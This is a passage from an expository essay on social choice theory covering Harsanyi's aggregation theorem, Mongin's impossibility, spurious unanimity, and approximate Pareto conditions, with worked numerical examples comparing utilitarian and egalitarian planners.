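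μ0(s)[v0(c) − v0(d)] = the sum of the terms aiμi(s)[vi(c) − vi(d)].

Because the tastes are independent, we can choose c and d so that only person i cares about the difference between them. All the other terms vanish, leaving

μ0(s)[v0(c) − v0(d)] = aiμi(s)[vi(c) − vi(d)].

Summing these equations over all states gives v0(c) − v0(d) = ai[vi(c) − vi(d)], since probabilities sum to one. If ai is positive, dividing each state's equation by this one gives μ0(s) = μi(s) for every s. So the planner must share the beliefs of everyone who has a positive weight. If no two people have the same beliefs, at most one person can have a positive weight, and the planner either adopts that person's preferences or is indifferent between all acts.

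A dictator arises only when people differ in both beliefs and tastes. If they have the same beliefs, Harsanyi's theorem applies, and if they have the same tastes, the planner can average their beliefs.

### Agreement for incompatible reasons

Suppose Erin wants a bus stop at the north end of their street and Frank wants it at the south end. They can settle the matter by a fair coin toss or by a vote of all the residents. Each has utility 1 for their preferred location and 0 for the other, and the time and trouble of a vote lowers each one's utility by 0.2. Each is 90% sure that their own side would win a vote. Each therefore expects 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 from the vote and 0.5 from the coin toss, so both prefer the vote.

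A planner who gives their tastes equal weight, unlike Erin and Frank, prefers the coin toss to the vote. Either location is worth ½ to this planner, so the vote is worth 0.3 and the coin toss 0.5, whatever the planner believes about the result. The violation of unanimity is 0.2, which is the entire range of the planner's utility, since only the cost of a vote matters to the planner. By the exact formula for the distance, no weighted sum of Erin's and Frank's expected utilities, with nonnegative weights, is closer to the planner's utility than the constant 0.4. Yet the planner has not neglected either of them. Erin and Frank agree only because at least one of them is badly wrong about the vote.

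Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, argued that society should not feel bound by agreements of this sort. The obituary *Philippe Mongin* credits him with the phrase "spurious unanimity" and illustrates it with two sides that agree to go to war because each is confident of winning. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) gives a milder example, in which supporters and opponents of an amendment both welcome a two-thirds rule because each camp believes that more than two thirds of voters are on its side.

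*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) distinguishes differences in belief from differences in taste on the grounds that tastes cannot be wrong, whereas incompatible beliefs suggest that at least one person is mistaken. Without this distinction, it might seem arbitrary to object only to differences in belief, since differences in taste also lead people to agree for different reasons. For example, two people may swap an apple for a pear because each prefers the other's fruit, and nobody thinks the trade suspect.

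### What approximation changes

If people's tastes nearly coincide, a planner can respect even spurious agreements closely without copying anyone's beliefs. Suppose that everyone's tastes are within ε/2 of person 1's at every consequence. Choose nonnegative weights λi that add up to one, and give the planner person 1's tastes v1 and the averaged beliefs

μ0 = λ1μ1 + ... + λNμN.

The weighted average of the individuals' expected utilities differs from the planner's utility by

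the sum of the terms λi × (i's expected value of vi(x(s)) − v1(x(s))).

Each expected value lies between −ε/2 and ε/2, so their weighted average does too. The planner is therefore within ε/2 of a weighted sum with nonnegative weights and satisfies ε-Semistrong Pareto over all acts.

Nascimento's Example 8 has two people, three prizes and three states. With ε = 0.1, the figures are as follows.

| | Utility of prizes 1, 2, 3 | Probability of states 1, 2, 3 |
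|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 0.15, 0.025, 1 | ½, ¼, ¼ |
| Person 2 | 0.1, −0.025, 1 | ¼, ¼, ½ |
| Average | 0.125, 0, 1 | ⅜, ¼, ⅜ |

The tastes differ by 0.05 for the first two prizes and agree on the third. They still meet Mongin's independence condition, as do the beliefs, so exact unanimity would require a dictator.

The act that gives prize 1 in state 1, prize 2 in state 2 and prize 3 in state 3 has an expected utility of about 0.331 for person 1 and 0.519 for person 2, an average of 0.425. A planner with person 1's tastes and the averaged beliefs values it at 0.4375, which is 0.0125 too high. For any act, this planner's error is 0.025 times the probability that person 2 assigns to the act yielding prize 1 or 2. The error is therefore between 0 and 0.025, well within the guaranteed 0.05. Adjusting the constant halves the maximum error to 0.0125.

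Person 1 remains a dictator of tastes in this solution, as Nascimento notes, though the power is slight when nobody's tastes differ much from person 1's. A planner can avoid even this by averaging the tastes as well as the beliefs. For two people with equal weights, a little algebra gives the average of u1 and u2 minus this planner's utility as

¼ × the sum over all states of [μ1(s) − μ2(s)][v1(x(s)) − v2(x(s))].

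The error is a product of the two disagreements, so it vanishes if either one does. Its largest size is

⅛ × (total difference in beliefs) × (oscillation of v1 − v2),

where the total difference in beliefs adds up |μ1(s) − μ2(s)| over the states. In Example 8, this is ⅛ × ½ × 0.05, or about 0.003. The planner who averages everything thus violates unanimity by at most about 0.006, although no planner other than a dictator can avoid violations altogether.

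For Erin and Frank, the same formula gives ⅛ × 1.6 × 2 = 0.4, the gap between the 0.7 they both expect from the vote and the planner's 0.3. Their disagreements are too large for approximation to help.

Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, studies people who consider many probability distributions and find some more plausible than others. When tastes are independent, exact unanimity requires that the distributions the planner finds most plausible also be among the most plausible for everyone with a positive weight. If no distribution is most plausible for everybody, the planner has to give someone zero weight, however similar their plausibility rankings are.

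Nakamura also allows consequences to range over a whole Euclidean space, with unbounded utilities. For planners and individuals who maximise expected utility, a tolerance of ε would then make no difference. The residual preserves mixtures, and a mixture-preserving function can stay between −ε/2 and ε/2 over a whole space only if it is constant. Near-unanimity would therefore be exact unanimity, and there would again be a dictator. Approximation helps in Example 8 because the difference in tastes is bounded when there are only three prizes.

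### Pooling tastes and beliefs separately

Another solution is to apply the Pareto condition only when everyone gives the same probabilities to the relevant events. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) did this in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* and found that the planner's tastes and beliefs are then linear combinations of individuals' tastes and beliefs, respectively.

The setting has infinitely many states, and everyone's beliefs are atomless, meaning that any event to which a person gives positive probability can be split into parts that the person considers less probable. By Lyapunov's theorem, for any number between 0 and 1, there is an event to which the planner and all the individuals give exactly that probability. Acts that depend only on such events work like ordinary lotteries, even if people disagree about the probabilities of all other events.

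Nascimento relaxes this approach with two conditions, one for tastes and one for beliefs. The condition for tastes, ε1-Lottery Pareto, is ε-Semistrong Pareto with tolerance ε1, applied only to lotteries whose probabilities everyone agrees on.

The condition on beliefs, ε2/2-Likelihood Dominance, uses bets between a good consequence and a bad one that everyone ranks the same way. Let E be any event and F an event with an agreed probability. If every individual finds a bet on E at least as good as a bet on F, the planner must find the bet on E at least as good as a bet on what remains of F after removing a part with probability ε2/2. (If F is less likely than that, nothing remains.) The planner's probability for an event can therefore fall below the lowest individual probability by at most ε2/2. Because the same is true of the event's complement, the planner's probability can also exceed the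 highest individual probability by at most ε2/2.

Proposition 2 states that the two conditions hold together if and only if

v0 = w0 + r, where w0 = a1v1 + ... + aNvN + b,

P0 = λ1P1 + ... + λNPN + R.

Here P0, P1, ..., PN are the beliefs of the planner and the individuals. All the weights are nonnegative, and the λi add up to one. The error r in tastes is at most ε1/2 at every consequence. The error R in beliefs has total variation at most ε2, which means that the planner's largest overestimate of any event's probability plus the largest underestimate is at most ε2.

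The first line follows from the theorem for shared probabilities. The second follows from a game in which one player chooses the weights λi and an opponent chooses an event E. The opponent's payoff is the weighted average of the individuals' probabilities for E, minus the planner's. If the opponent moves first, the other player can put all the weight on the person who thinks E least likely, which limits the payoff to ε2/2. By the minimax theorem, some fixed weights achieve the same limit against every event. This limit applies to both an event and its complement, so the averaged probabilities never differ from the planner's by more than ε2/2, and the total variation is at most ε2.

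The two errors combine easily. Replacing the planner's tastes v0 with the pooled tastes w0 changes the expected utility of an act by at most ε1/2. Replacing the planner's beliefs with the pooled ones moves a probability of at most ε2/2 from some states to others, and each unit moved changes expected utility by at most the oscillation of w0. The planner's utility for any act is therefore within

ε1/2 + (ε2/2) × (oscillation of w0)

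of the expected value of the pooled tastes under the pooled beliefs. If ε1 = 0.05, ε2 = 0.1 and the pooled tastes run from 0 to 1, the bound is 0.075.

This nearby function combines everyone's tastes with everyone's beliefs, so it is not a weighted sum of the individuals' own expected utilities. Erin's wish for a northern stop, for example, is weighted partly by Frank's estimate of the vote. Suppose that Erin and Frank's planner gives the north a 50% chance of winning, the average of their estimates, and that the states also include a continuous random draw whose probabilities everyone agrees on. Proposition 2 then holds with both tolerances at zero. Over all acts, however, the same planner violates unanimity by the full range of the planner's utility. Because the ε in ε-Semistrong Pareto measures something different from the pair ε1 and ε2, anyone reporting near-unanimity has to state which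 agreements they mean.

### Bets against the planner's beliefs

The error in beliefs can also be measured in money. Nascimento (2023), in *Bounded arbitrage and nearly rational behavior*, proved that the total-variation distance from the planner's beliefs to the nearest average of individual beliefs equals the largest sure gain from bets of normalised size. A gain is sure here if a bettor can expect at least that much whichever individual has the right probabilities. Bet size is normalised because doubling every stake would double the gain.

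In a three-state example from that paper, the planner gives each state a probability of ⅓. One individual's probabilities are ⅔, ⅓ and 0, and the other's are ⅓, ⅔ and 0. Suppose the planner will buy or sell tickets for a third of a dollar each, and each ticket pays $1 if a given state occurs. A bettor buys one ticket on each of the first two states and sells one on the third, at a net cost of a third of a dollar. If the individuals are right that the third state is impossible, the bettor collects $1 and gains two thirds of a dollar. An equal average of the individuals' beliefs gives ½, ½ and 0, which differ from the planner's probabilities by 1/6, 1/6 and ⅓, so the distance is also ⅔.

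Comparing the probabilities of events one at a time can miss such a gain when there are finitely many states. Suppose two advisers assess an election with three candidates.

| | First wins | Second wins | Third wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser 1 | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| Adviser 2 | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Planner | 40% | 30% | 30% |

The planner's probability for every event lies between the advisers', but no average of the advisers' beliefs equals the planner's. To match the planner's 40% for the first candidate, the average must give the second 18% and the third 42%. The difference shows up in a finer event, where a bet pays if the second candidate wins, or if the first wins and a separate random draw with a 40% chance succeeds. Both advisers give this event a probability of 34%, while the planner gives it 46%. The distance is twice this 12-point difference, or 0.24. When beliefs have no atoms,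 the states already include such finer events, and Nascimento shows that checking events is then enough.

The same paper restates the result as a Pareto condition on payoffs. If every individual expects at least as much from payoff f as from payoff g, the planner's expectation of f may be lower than that of g by at most

(ε/2) × (oscillation of f − g).

The last factor is necessary because payoffs have no natural limit. If the tolerance were fixed, multiplying all the payoffs by a million would make even a tiny violation exceed it, so only exact unanimity would satisfy the condition.

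A planner can also combine an outside opinion, with weight ε, and an average of the individuals' beliefs, with weight 1 − ε. The distance is then at most 2ε. Nascimento gives a slightly different Pareto condition for this case. In the three-state example, the planner puts weight ⅔ on the equal average and ⅓ on certainty that the third state will occur, and the distance is exactly 2ε.

### Which agreements to respect

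A planner who sets aside some agreements needs a rule for deciding which ones to respect. The no-betting condition of Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler requires that there be some belief that everyone could share and still prefer the chosen option. The vote about the bus stop fails this condition because Erin prefers it to the coin toss only if the north has at least a 70% chance of winning, and Frank only if that chance is at most 30%.

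People who share beliefs can still be spuriously unanimous if they are unsure of their probabilities. Suppose Erin and Frank both regard any chance from 10% to 90% as possible, and call one option at least as good as another only if it is at least as good under every chance in that range. Neither finds the coin toss at least as good as the vote, Erin because the north might be a strong favourite and Frank because the south might be. A condition called Pareto* then requires that the planner not find it at least as good either. But a planner with averaged tastes finds the coin toss better under every belief.

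*Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) uses a similar example, with two politicians, to show that Pareto* leads to an impossibility. The paper therefore applies the condition only where tastes are shared, and the planner must then consider every combination of individual beliefs. The condition does not cause this problem for lotteries with agreed probabilities. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, prove that the condition has a utilitarian form for such lotteries, provided that there is at least one pair of outcomes that every utility function anyone considers ranks the same way.

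Pivato and Tchouante (2024) point out in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* that even agreement about probabilities can mislead. Suppose a leak is in pipe A, B or C, with probabilities 3/7, 3/7 and 1/7. One engineer inspects B and finds it sound, while another inspects A and finds it sound. The first now gives A a probability of 3/4, the second gives B 3/4, and both give C 1/4. They agree that the leak is probably in A or B, so both would rather dig up those two pipes than C. But their two inspections together show that the leak is in C.

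Pivato and Tchouante call this problem "complementary ignorance", a term from earlier work by Mongin and Pivato. Under the restricted condition of Gilboa and colleagues, the planner would have to follow the engineers. Averaging the engineers' beliefs doesn't help, since every average gives C a probability of ¼. If a planner combined the two inspections and became certain of C, the planner's beliefs would be at a distance of 1.5 from the nearest average, out of a maximum of 2. A large error R can therefore mean that the planner is better informed than anyone else. Pivato and Tchouante add that a planner who knows enough about people's beliefs to see that they agree about probabilities already knows enough to pool their private information.

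Their alternative uses events on which people with very different beliefs must nearly agree. People may disagree widely about next year's rainfall, but if their beliefs are reasonably smooth, they will all give a probability of about one tenth to the event that a late digit in its exact measurement is 0, and they will agree more closely for later digits. Pivato and Tchouante apply a Pareto condition only to preferences that persist in the limit as such events become finer. If everyone ranks some pair of lotteries the same way, this condition holds exactly when the planner's tastes are a weighted sum of individual tastes with nonnegative weights. It does not restrict the planner's beliefs, and new information about the rainfall does not affect it. A separate condition on bets with two outcomes governs beliefs. In their view, a single theorem need not cover both tastes and beliefs, because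 how to weigh people's interests is an ethical question and what to believe is an epistemic one.

Some unanimous preferences may not deserve respect, for reasons unrelated to probability. *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences* (Mori 2026) replaces the Pareto condition with a requirement that the planner defer to a person whenever only that person's outcome is at stake. If people's concerns for themselves are separable from their concerns for others, the planner's utility is then a positively weighted sum of their self-regarding utilities. With a modified condition, the result extends to people who disagree about probabilities. The planner's beliefs are then an affine combination of theirs, with weights that add up to one but need not all be positive.

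Such a planner can violate unanimity even without uncertainty. Suppose two brothers each gain 1 from their own gambling and lose 2 from disapproval of the other's. Both prefer a ban, which gives each 0 instead of −1. A planner who counts only their self-regarding utilities, with a weight of 1 on each, values gambling by both at 2 and a ban at 0. The violation is 2, which is again the entire range of the planner's utility.

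## What a small distance says about rankings, choices and utilitarianism

Suppose a planner satisfies ε-Semistrong Pareto, and let w be a weighted sum within ε/2 of the planner's utility u0 at every lottery. Then w and u0 can rank two lotteries differently only if the planner's utilities for them differ by at most ε.

### Rankings and choices

Suppose first that the planner prefers x to y by more than ε. Since w is at most ε/2 below u0 at x and at most ε/2 above it at y,

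w(x) − w(y) ≥ [u0(x) − ε/2] − [u0(y) + ε/2] = u0(x) − u0(y) − ε > 0.

So w also ranks x above y. Swapping the two functions in this argument shows that the planner prefers x to y whenever w(x) exceeds w(y) by more than ε.

The threshold cannot be lowered. The council that values having both a pool and a library at 1 prefers the all-or-nothing toss to the either-or toss by 0.05, which is exactly its ε. Its nearest weighted sum, w, is 0.475 for both tosses. If the either-or toss also carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of both buildings, w would be higher for that toss, although the council would still prefer the all-or-nothing toss by 0.049.

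Any planner who violates unanimity must disagree with w in this way about some pair. A planner who agreed with w about every pair would have the same utility function up to a change of scale and zero point. That function would also be a weighted sum, so the planner would never violate unanimity.

Now suppose that the planner chooses from a menu, which can be any set of lotteries, and picks a lottery x that is best according to w. For any other lottery y on the menu,

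u0(y) ≤ w(y) + ε/2 ≤ w(x) + ε/2 ≤ u0(x) + ε.

A planner who chooses by the weighted sum thus loses at most ε, however many lotteries are on the menu. If no lottery on the menu maximizes w, the planner can pick one whose value of w is within δ of the supremum and lose at most ε + δ.

These losses do not build up over a series of swaps. Suppose the council replaces its plan a hundred times, and w ranks each new plan at least as high as the one before. Then w ranks the last plan at least as high as the first, so the council loses at most ε in total. The same is true if everyone finds each new plan at least as good as the one before, because everyone then finds the last at least as good as the first. But if the council instead accepted any swap that lowers its utility by at most ε, then with ε = 0.05 and a utility range of 1, twenty swaps could take it from its best option to its worst.

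### A small ε with most rankings reversed

A guarantee of losing at most ε is of little use when the options differ by less than ε. Suppose a town's dam needs repair. The council can choose one of eleven designs that differ only in appearance, or let the dam collapse. The residents all have the same tastes, so a single utility u1 represents them.

| Prize | Residents (u1) | Council (u0) |
|---|---|---|
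| Collapse | 0 | 0 |
| Design 1 | 1 | 0.990 |
| Design 2 | 0.999 | 0.991 |
| ... | ... | ... |
| Design 11 | 0.990 | 1 |

The best weight on the residents is 0.99. With this weight, e = u0 − 0.99u1 is 0 for a collapse and for design 1, and rises to 0.0199 for design 11. The worst pair is design 11 and a lottery that gives design 1 with probability 0.99 and a collapse otherwise. The residents are indifferent between them, but the council values design 11 at 1 and the lottery at 0.9801. So ε is 0.0199, or about 2% of the council's range.

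Yet the council and the weighted sum rank all 55 pairs of designs in opposite order. They agree only about the 11 pairs that include the collapse, so they disagree about 83% of all pairs of prizes. With 101 designs spread evenly over the same utilities, they would disagree about 98% of the pairs, and ε would not change.

A council that chose a design by the weighted sum would pick design 1, its least favourite. It would lose 0.01, which is less than ε but the most it could lose by choosing among the designs. If nobody is seriously considering a collapse, an analyst should recalculate ε for the designs alone. The largest violation is then 0.01, the council's whole range over the designs, and the nearest weighted sum is a constant.

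A planner can also have a large ε and very few reversed rankings. Suppose a planner and the residents rank 999 prizes identically, but the planner ranks one more prize last and the residents rank it first. They disagree about only 999 of the 499,500 pairs, or 0.2%. But the gap between the planner's utilities for its best prize and the disputed one is the full range of the planner's utilities, so ε is as large as it can be.

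### Theorems about frequency and theorems about size

The best-known quantitative theorem in social choice measures frequency. Arrow's theorem concerns rules that turn voters' rankings of three or more options into a social preference between each pair. Under independence of irrelevant alternatives, the social preference between two options depends only on how the voters rank those two. A rule that meets this condition, follows unanimous preferences and never produces a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, always copies the same voter.

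Mossel (2009), in *A Quantitative Arrow Theorem*, asks how often cycles must occur. Voters pick their rankings independently at random, with every ranking equally likely. The distance between two rules is the probability that their results differ. For three options, Arrow's theorem alone implies only that a rule outside the cycle-free class produces a cycle with probability at least 1/6ⁿ, where n is the number of voters. For ten voters that is about one in 60 million, which might be small enough to ignore in practice.

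Mossel proved a bound that does not depend on the number of voters. For every ε there is a δ such that any rule that satisfies independence and produces cycles with probability below δ is within k²ε of a rule that never produces them, where k is the number of options. These cycle-free rules are unattractive because each one either has a dictator over some of the options or always places certain options above others. Majority voting is far from all of them, and according to *A Phase Transition in Arrow's Theorem* (2020), it produces cycles with probability over 8% when voters rank the options at random.

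Other authors have relaxed different conditions. *Complete Characterization of Functions Satisfying the Conditions of Arrow's Theorem* (2009) reports that a rule that produces no cycles and satisfies independence for most profiles must agree with a dictator on most profiles. *Classification aggregation* (2026) lists similar results, including approximate versions of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which concerns voters who misreport their preferences.

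A rule can be close to another in Mossel's sense and still give terrible results on rare profiles. Nascimento's theorem involves only one profile, and its bound applies to every lottery. The two bounds also differ in strength. For the planner, the distance is exactly half the largest violation. Mossel's δ is exp(−C/ε²¹) for some positive constant C, so when ε is 0.1 the exponent is −C × 10²¹. Mossel expects the true relation to be much better, with δ a fixed power of ε.

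A practical advantage of frequency is that random sampling can estimate it. Mossel points out that one can test a rule for cycles by drawing a random profile and looking at the result. But sampling is a poor way to find the largest violation. In the example with 1,000 prizes, someone who checked 100 random pairs would have only about an 18% chance of seeing the disputed prize, although the violation is as large as the planner's range.

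Two theorems from other fields measure size, as Nascimento's does. Hellman's *Almost Common Priors* studies players whose beliefs may not come from a common prior, a single probability distribution that each player has updated on private information. If there is a common prior, no bet can look favourable to every player whatever information they receive. Hellman defines a distance δ from the nearest common prior and shows that if payoffs lie between −1 and 1, no bet can lead every player to expect a gain of more than δ whatever information they receive. This limit grows with the stakes, much as a violation grows when we rescale the planner's utility. But if δ is below one billionth, a bet may need stakes of billions of dollars for everyone to expect a gain of more than a few pennies.

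The second is the asset-pricing theorem of Acciaio and colleagues, in which traders pay a small cost in proportion to their holdings. Acciaio and colleagues also find that whether the amount of arbitrage stays nearly the same after a small change in the market depends on how the change is measured. A distance would not work if it treated two markets as close when their prices could differ greatly with a small probability. Suppose an asset rises by $1 with probability 99.9% and otherwise falls by $1. If the rare fall becomes a rise, the price changes in only one case in a thousand, but every buyer is now certain to make $1. The planner's distance, like arbitrage, depends on the worst case.

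### Does the weighted sum add up welfare?

Nascimento calls a planner with a small ε "approximately utilitarian". A utilitarian in the moral sense adds up welfare, but Sen objected that nothing independent of choices between lotteries shows that expected utilities are amounts of welfare.

Suppose, for example, that Ann's and Ben's welfare can each be anything from 0 to 1, and that both are cautious, each with an expected-utility function equal to the square root of welfare. One planner adds up the square roots and so respects unanimity exactly, which makes ε zero. But as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain, a concave function like this gives prioritarianism, the view that a gain in welfare matters more when it goes to someone worse off. If welfare could go up to 10, this planner would prefer 5 units each to 10 for one person and none for the other, although the total is the same.

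A second planner adds up welfare itself and maximizes the expected total. Ann and Ben are indifferent between a certain welfare of ¼ each and a fair coin toss that gives both of them either 1 or 0, since the expected square root of welfare is ½ in both cases. The second planner values the certain option at ½ and the toss at 1. This difference of ½ is the largest possible violation, and it is a quarter of the planner's range of 0 to 2. If Sen is right about welfare, the second planner is the utilitarian and fails the unanimity test badly, while the first is a prioritarian and passes it.

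Weymark's complaint that expected-utility representations are arbitrary concerns the form of the sum. Fleurbaey and Mongin explain that if we use other representations, the theorem gives only an additively separable criterion, meaning one that becomes a sum after suitable transformations.

One version of the approximate theorem avoids both objections because it is stated only in terms of rankings. A planner satisfies ε-Semistrong Pareto if and only if there is another ranking that follows expected utility, respects unanimity exactly, and never leaves the planner more than ε worse off when used to choose from a menu. The argument about menus above proves one direction. The other follows from treating any pair that everyone ranks the same way as a menu of two options. This equivalence holds whatever the numbers represent, but it doesn't establish that the planner is nearly a utilitarian.

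**Harsanyi and the choice of a scale.** Harsanyi did not accept that there was a further question about welfare. In a rejoinder that Greaves quotes, he accused Sen of proposing an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation", in which people act as utilitarians but refuse to use the name. Greaves suggests that Harsanyi may have thought a quantity has no meaning without a way to measure it, while Sen relied on introspection. Greaves finds neither position tenable.

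Greaves's own defence is that well-being had no settled scale before decision theory, which she supports partly by comparing "well-being" with "mass". Special relativity distinguishes an object's rest mass from the ratio of its momentum to its velocity, and Newton's followers had not settled which of the two they meant. A modern textbook that picks one makes an old word precise, and Harsanyi could do the same for "well-being".

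If we accept Harsanyi's scale, the error of ε/2 is an error in a weighted total of well-being. But the distance from utilitarianism depends on the scale, so if the scale was open beforehand, the distance was too. For example, the planner who adds up square roots is at distance zero on Harsanyi's scale, but if we keep the original welfare numbers, the nearest weighted sum of them is ¼ away, an eighth of that planner's range. Reducing ε cannot close this gap, because ε is already zero.

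**Attitudes to risk.** Gustafsson and Kowalczyk describe another way to close the gap, Bernoulli's Hypothesis, which holds that one prospect is at least as good for a person as another exactly when its expected well-being is at least as high. Expected utility is then a linear function of well-being, and the weighted sum is a sum of well-being. They admit that the hypothesis looks implausible, since it implies that gambling all one's well-being on double or nothing is no worse than keeping it. They defend it indirectly, by arguing that Harsanyi's premises and impartiality already require everyone to have the same attitude to risk in well-being. Neutrality seems the natural choice for that shared attitude because it is symmetric.

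An approximate theorem does not need the hypothesis to be exactly true. Suppose that each person's expected utility ui is within δi of a positive multiple of their expected welfare, plus a constant. Replacing each ui in the weighted sum then shows that the planner is within

ε/2 + a1δ1 + ... + aNδN

of a weighted sum of expected welfare. For Ann and Ben with their square roots, each δi is 1/8 and each weight is 1, which gives the distance of ¼ found above. Milder caution costs much less. If welfare is h and utility is h + 0.08h(1 − h), a person would give up an even chance of 0 or 1 for a certain welfare of about 0.48. In this case δi is only 0.01. Sen's objection thus becomes a question of degree, although answering it still requires a measure of welfare that does not come from choices under risk.

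Fleurbaey and Mongin start from such a measure, since they assume that a classical utilitarian's ranking can extend to lotteries and still obey expected utility and unanimity. Suppose Ann gains one unit of welfare and Ben loses one. Total welfare stays the same, so the value of the utilitarian's expected-utility function does too. By Harsanyi's theorem, that function is a weighted sum of Ann's and Ben's expected utilities. Ann's weighted gain in expected utility must therefore equal Ben's weighted loss, whatever welfare levels they started from. This is possible only if each person's expected utility rises by a fixed amount for each unit of welfare.

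This argument suits the approximate theorem because its assumption concerns the imaginary utilitarian, not the planner under study. The individual utilities are therefore linear in welfare even if the planner violates unanimity. Every δi is then zero, and the planner is within ε/2 of a weighted sum of classical welfare.

The assumption rules out Ann and Ben's square roots. Both would rather have a welfare of ½ each for certain than toss a coin for a single unit of welfare, but a utilitarian who follows expected utility is indifferent, because total welfare is 1 in every outcome. Anyone who thinks people can be this cautious must conclude that no classical utilitarian can both follow expected utility and respect unanimity. Fleurbaey and Mongin accept that a critic can escape their conclusion by rejecting one of those two conditions, but they think this objection is different from Sen's.

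**Unequal weights.** Even if the weighted sum w adds up welfare, the weights may differ, and Greaves agrees with Harsanyi's critics that the theorem supports only weighted utilitarianism. If we can compare people's utilities, near-impartiality limits how much the weights differ. Suppose everyone's utility is on a common scale from 0 to 1, and that when Ann is at 1 and Ben at 0, exchanging their positions changes the planner's utility u0 by at most η. The same exchange changes w by the difference between their weights. Since changes in w and u0 never differ by more than ε, the two weights differ by at most η + ε.

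### Equal outcomes and equal chances

Planners may also violate these conditions on purpose. McCarthy and colleagues regard indifference to equality of outcomes and equality of prospects as characteristic of Harsanyi's utilitarianism. A planner who cares about equal outcomes violates unanimity, while one who cares about equal prospects violates expected utility. Only the concern for equal outcomes shows up in ε.

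Suppose a school can offer places to Ann, to Ben, to both or to neither, and each of them has utility 1 with a place and 0 without. The outcome egalitarian values each outcome at the utility of the worse-off person and then takes the expected value. The chance egalitarian first works out each person's expected utility and then values the lottery at the lower of the two.

| Lottery | Average expected utility | Outcome egalitarian | Chance egalitarian |
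|---|---|---|---|
| A place for Ann only, for certain | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| Either-or toss: one place, for Ann or Ben | ½ | 0 | ½ |
| All-or-nothing toss: places for both or neither | ½ | ½ | ½ |

The outcome egalitarian follows expected utility. Ann and Ben are indifferent between the all-or-nothing toss and the either-or toss, but the egalitarian prefers the all-or-nothing toss by ½. This is the largest violation, so ε is ½ and the distance to the nearest weighted sum is ¼.

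The chance egalitarian never violates unanimity. If both people have at least as high an expected utility under x as under y, then the lower of the two expected utilities is also at least as high under x, so ε is zero. But this planner's utility does not preserve mixtures. It is 0 for a place for Ann and 0 for a place for Ben, but ½ for a coin toss between them. Any weighted sum gives the toss the average of its values for the two outcomes, so it must differ from the planner's utility by at least ¼ on one of the three options. The distance is again exactly ¼, while the bound of ε/2 would be zero. The extra term for a planner who only nearly follows expected utility covers this case, but it gives a bound of 1, the whole range of the planner's utility.

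A small ε therefore limits how much a planner can care about equal outcomes, but not how much they can care about equal chances. The limit is strict in large groups. With N applicants, refusing one at random gives each the same chance of admission as a lottery that admits everyone with probability 1 − 1/N and otherwise nobody, but the outcome egalitarian values the first at 0 and the second at 1 − 1/N. With ten applicants, ε is 0.9.

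**The dispute over outcomes.** A utilitarian can object that the outcome egalitarian worsens people's prospects for something none of them wants. The council that values both buildings at 1 values a 46% chance of both at 0.46 and a coin toss between the pool and the library at 0.45, so it prefers the 46% chance. That choice lowers each resident's chance of getting what they want from 50% to 46%. Harsanyi's unanimity condition excludes such choices because, as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk say, it makes moral evaluation depend only on how good things are for individuals.

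If the residents themselves dislike unequal outcomes, their utilities should include that dislike. They would then prefer the all-or-nothing toss too, and a council that shared their preference would not violate unanimity. Utilitarians can also favour an equal division of money, because an extra dollar usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one.

Egalitarians reply that unanimity about prospects depends on ignorance. Ann and Ben are indifferent between the two tosses only because neither knows who would lose the either-or toss, but the planner knows that one of them certainly will. Greaves lists several authors who reject unanimity about prospects, including Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve, who wrote *Decide as you would with full information!* Such critics can keep the Pareto principle for sure outcomes. The outcome egalitarian in the table does so, because raising one person's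 utility without lowering the other's never lowers the worse-off person's utility. On this view, an ε of ½ is a consequence of a defensible principle, and there is no reason to want it smaller.

**The dispute over chances.** Peter Diamond raised the other concern in a 1967 comment on Harsanyi. If a planner can give a single place to either Ann or Ben and finds the two outcomes equally good, expected utility theory requires the planner to be indifferent between tossing a coin and giving the place to Ann. Diamond thought the toss could be better because it gives Ben a fair chance.

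Harsanyi replied in a 1975 paper on whether welfare economists have "a special exemption from Bayesian rationality". One difficulty for Diamond's planner arises after the coin toss. Suppose Ann wins. The planner can then give her the place or toss again. If a toss is always better than a certain place for Ann, the planner should toss again, and so on without end.

Diamond's planner can answer that Ben has already had his chance. But then a place that Ann wins in a fair toss is a different outcome from one she gets through favouritism, and the planner should list them as separate prizes. The planner can then satisfy expected utility and still value the first prize more than the second by some amount f. If Ann and Ben care about fair treatment, their own utilities will also differ between the two prizes, and utilitarians can accept the planner's preference. If Ann and Ben care only about who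 gets the place, both are indifferent between the prizes but the planner is not. This violates unanimity by f, so the concern for fair chances now counts towards ε, which must be at least f.
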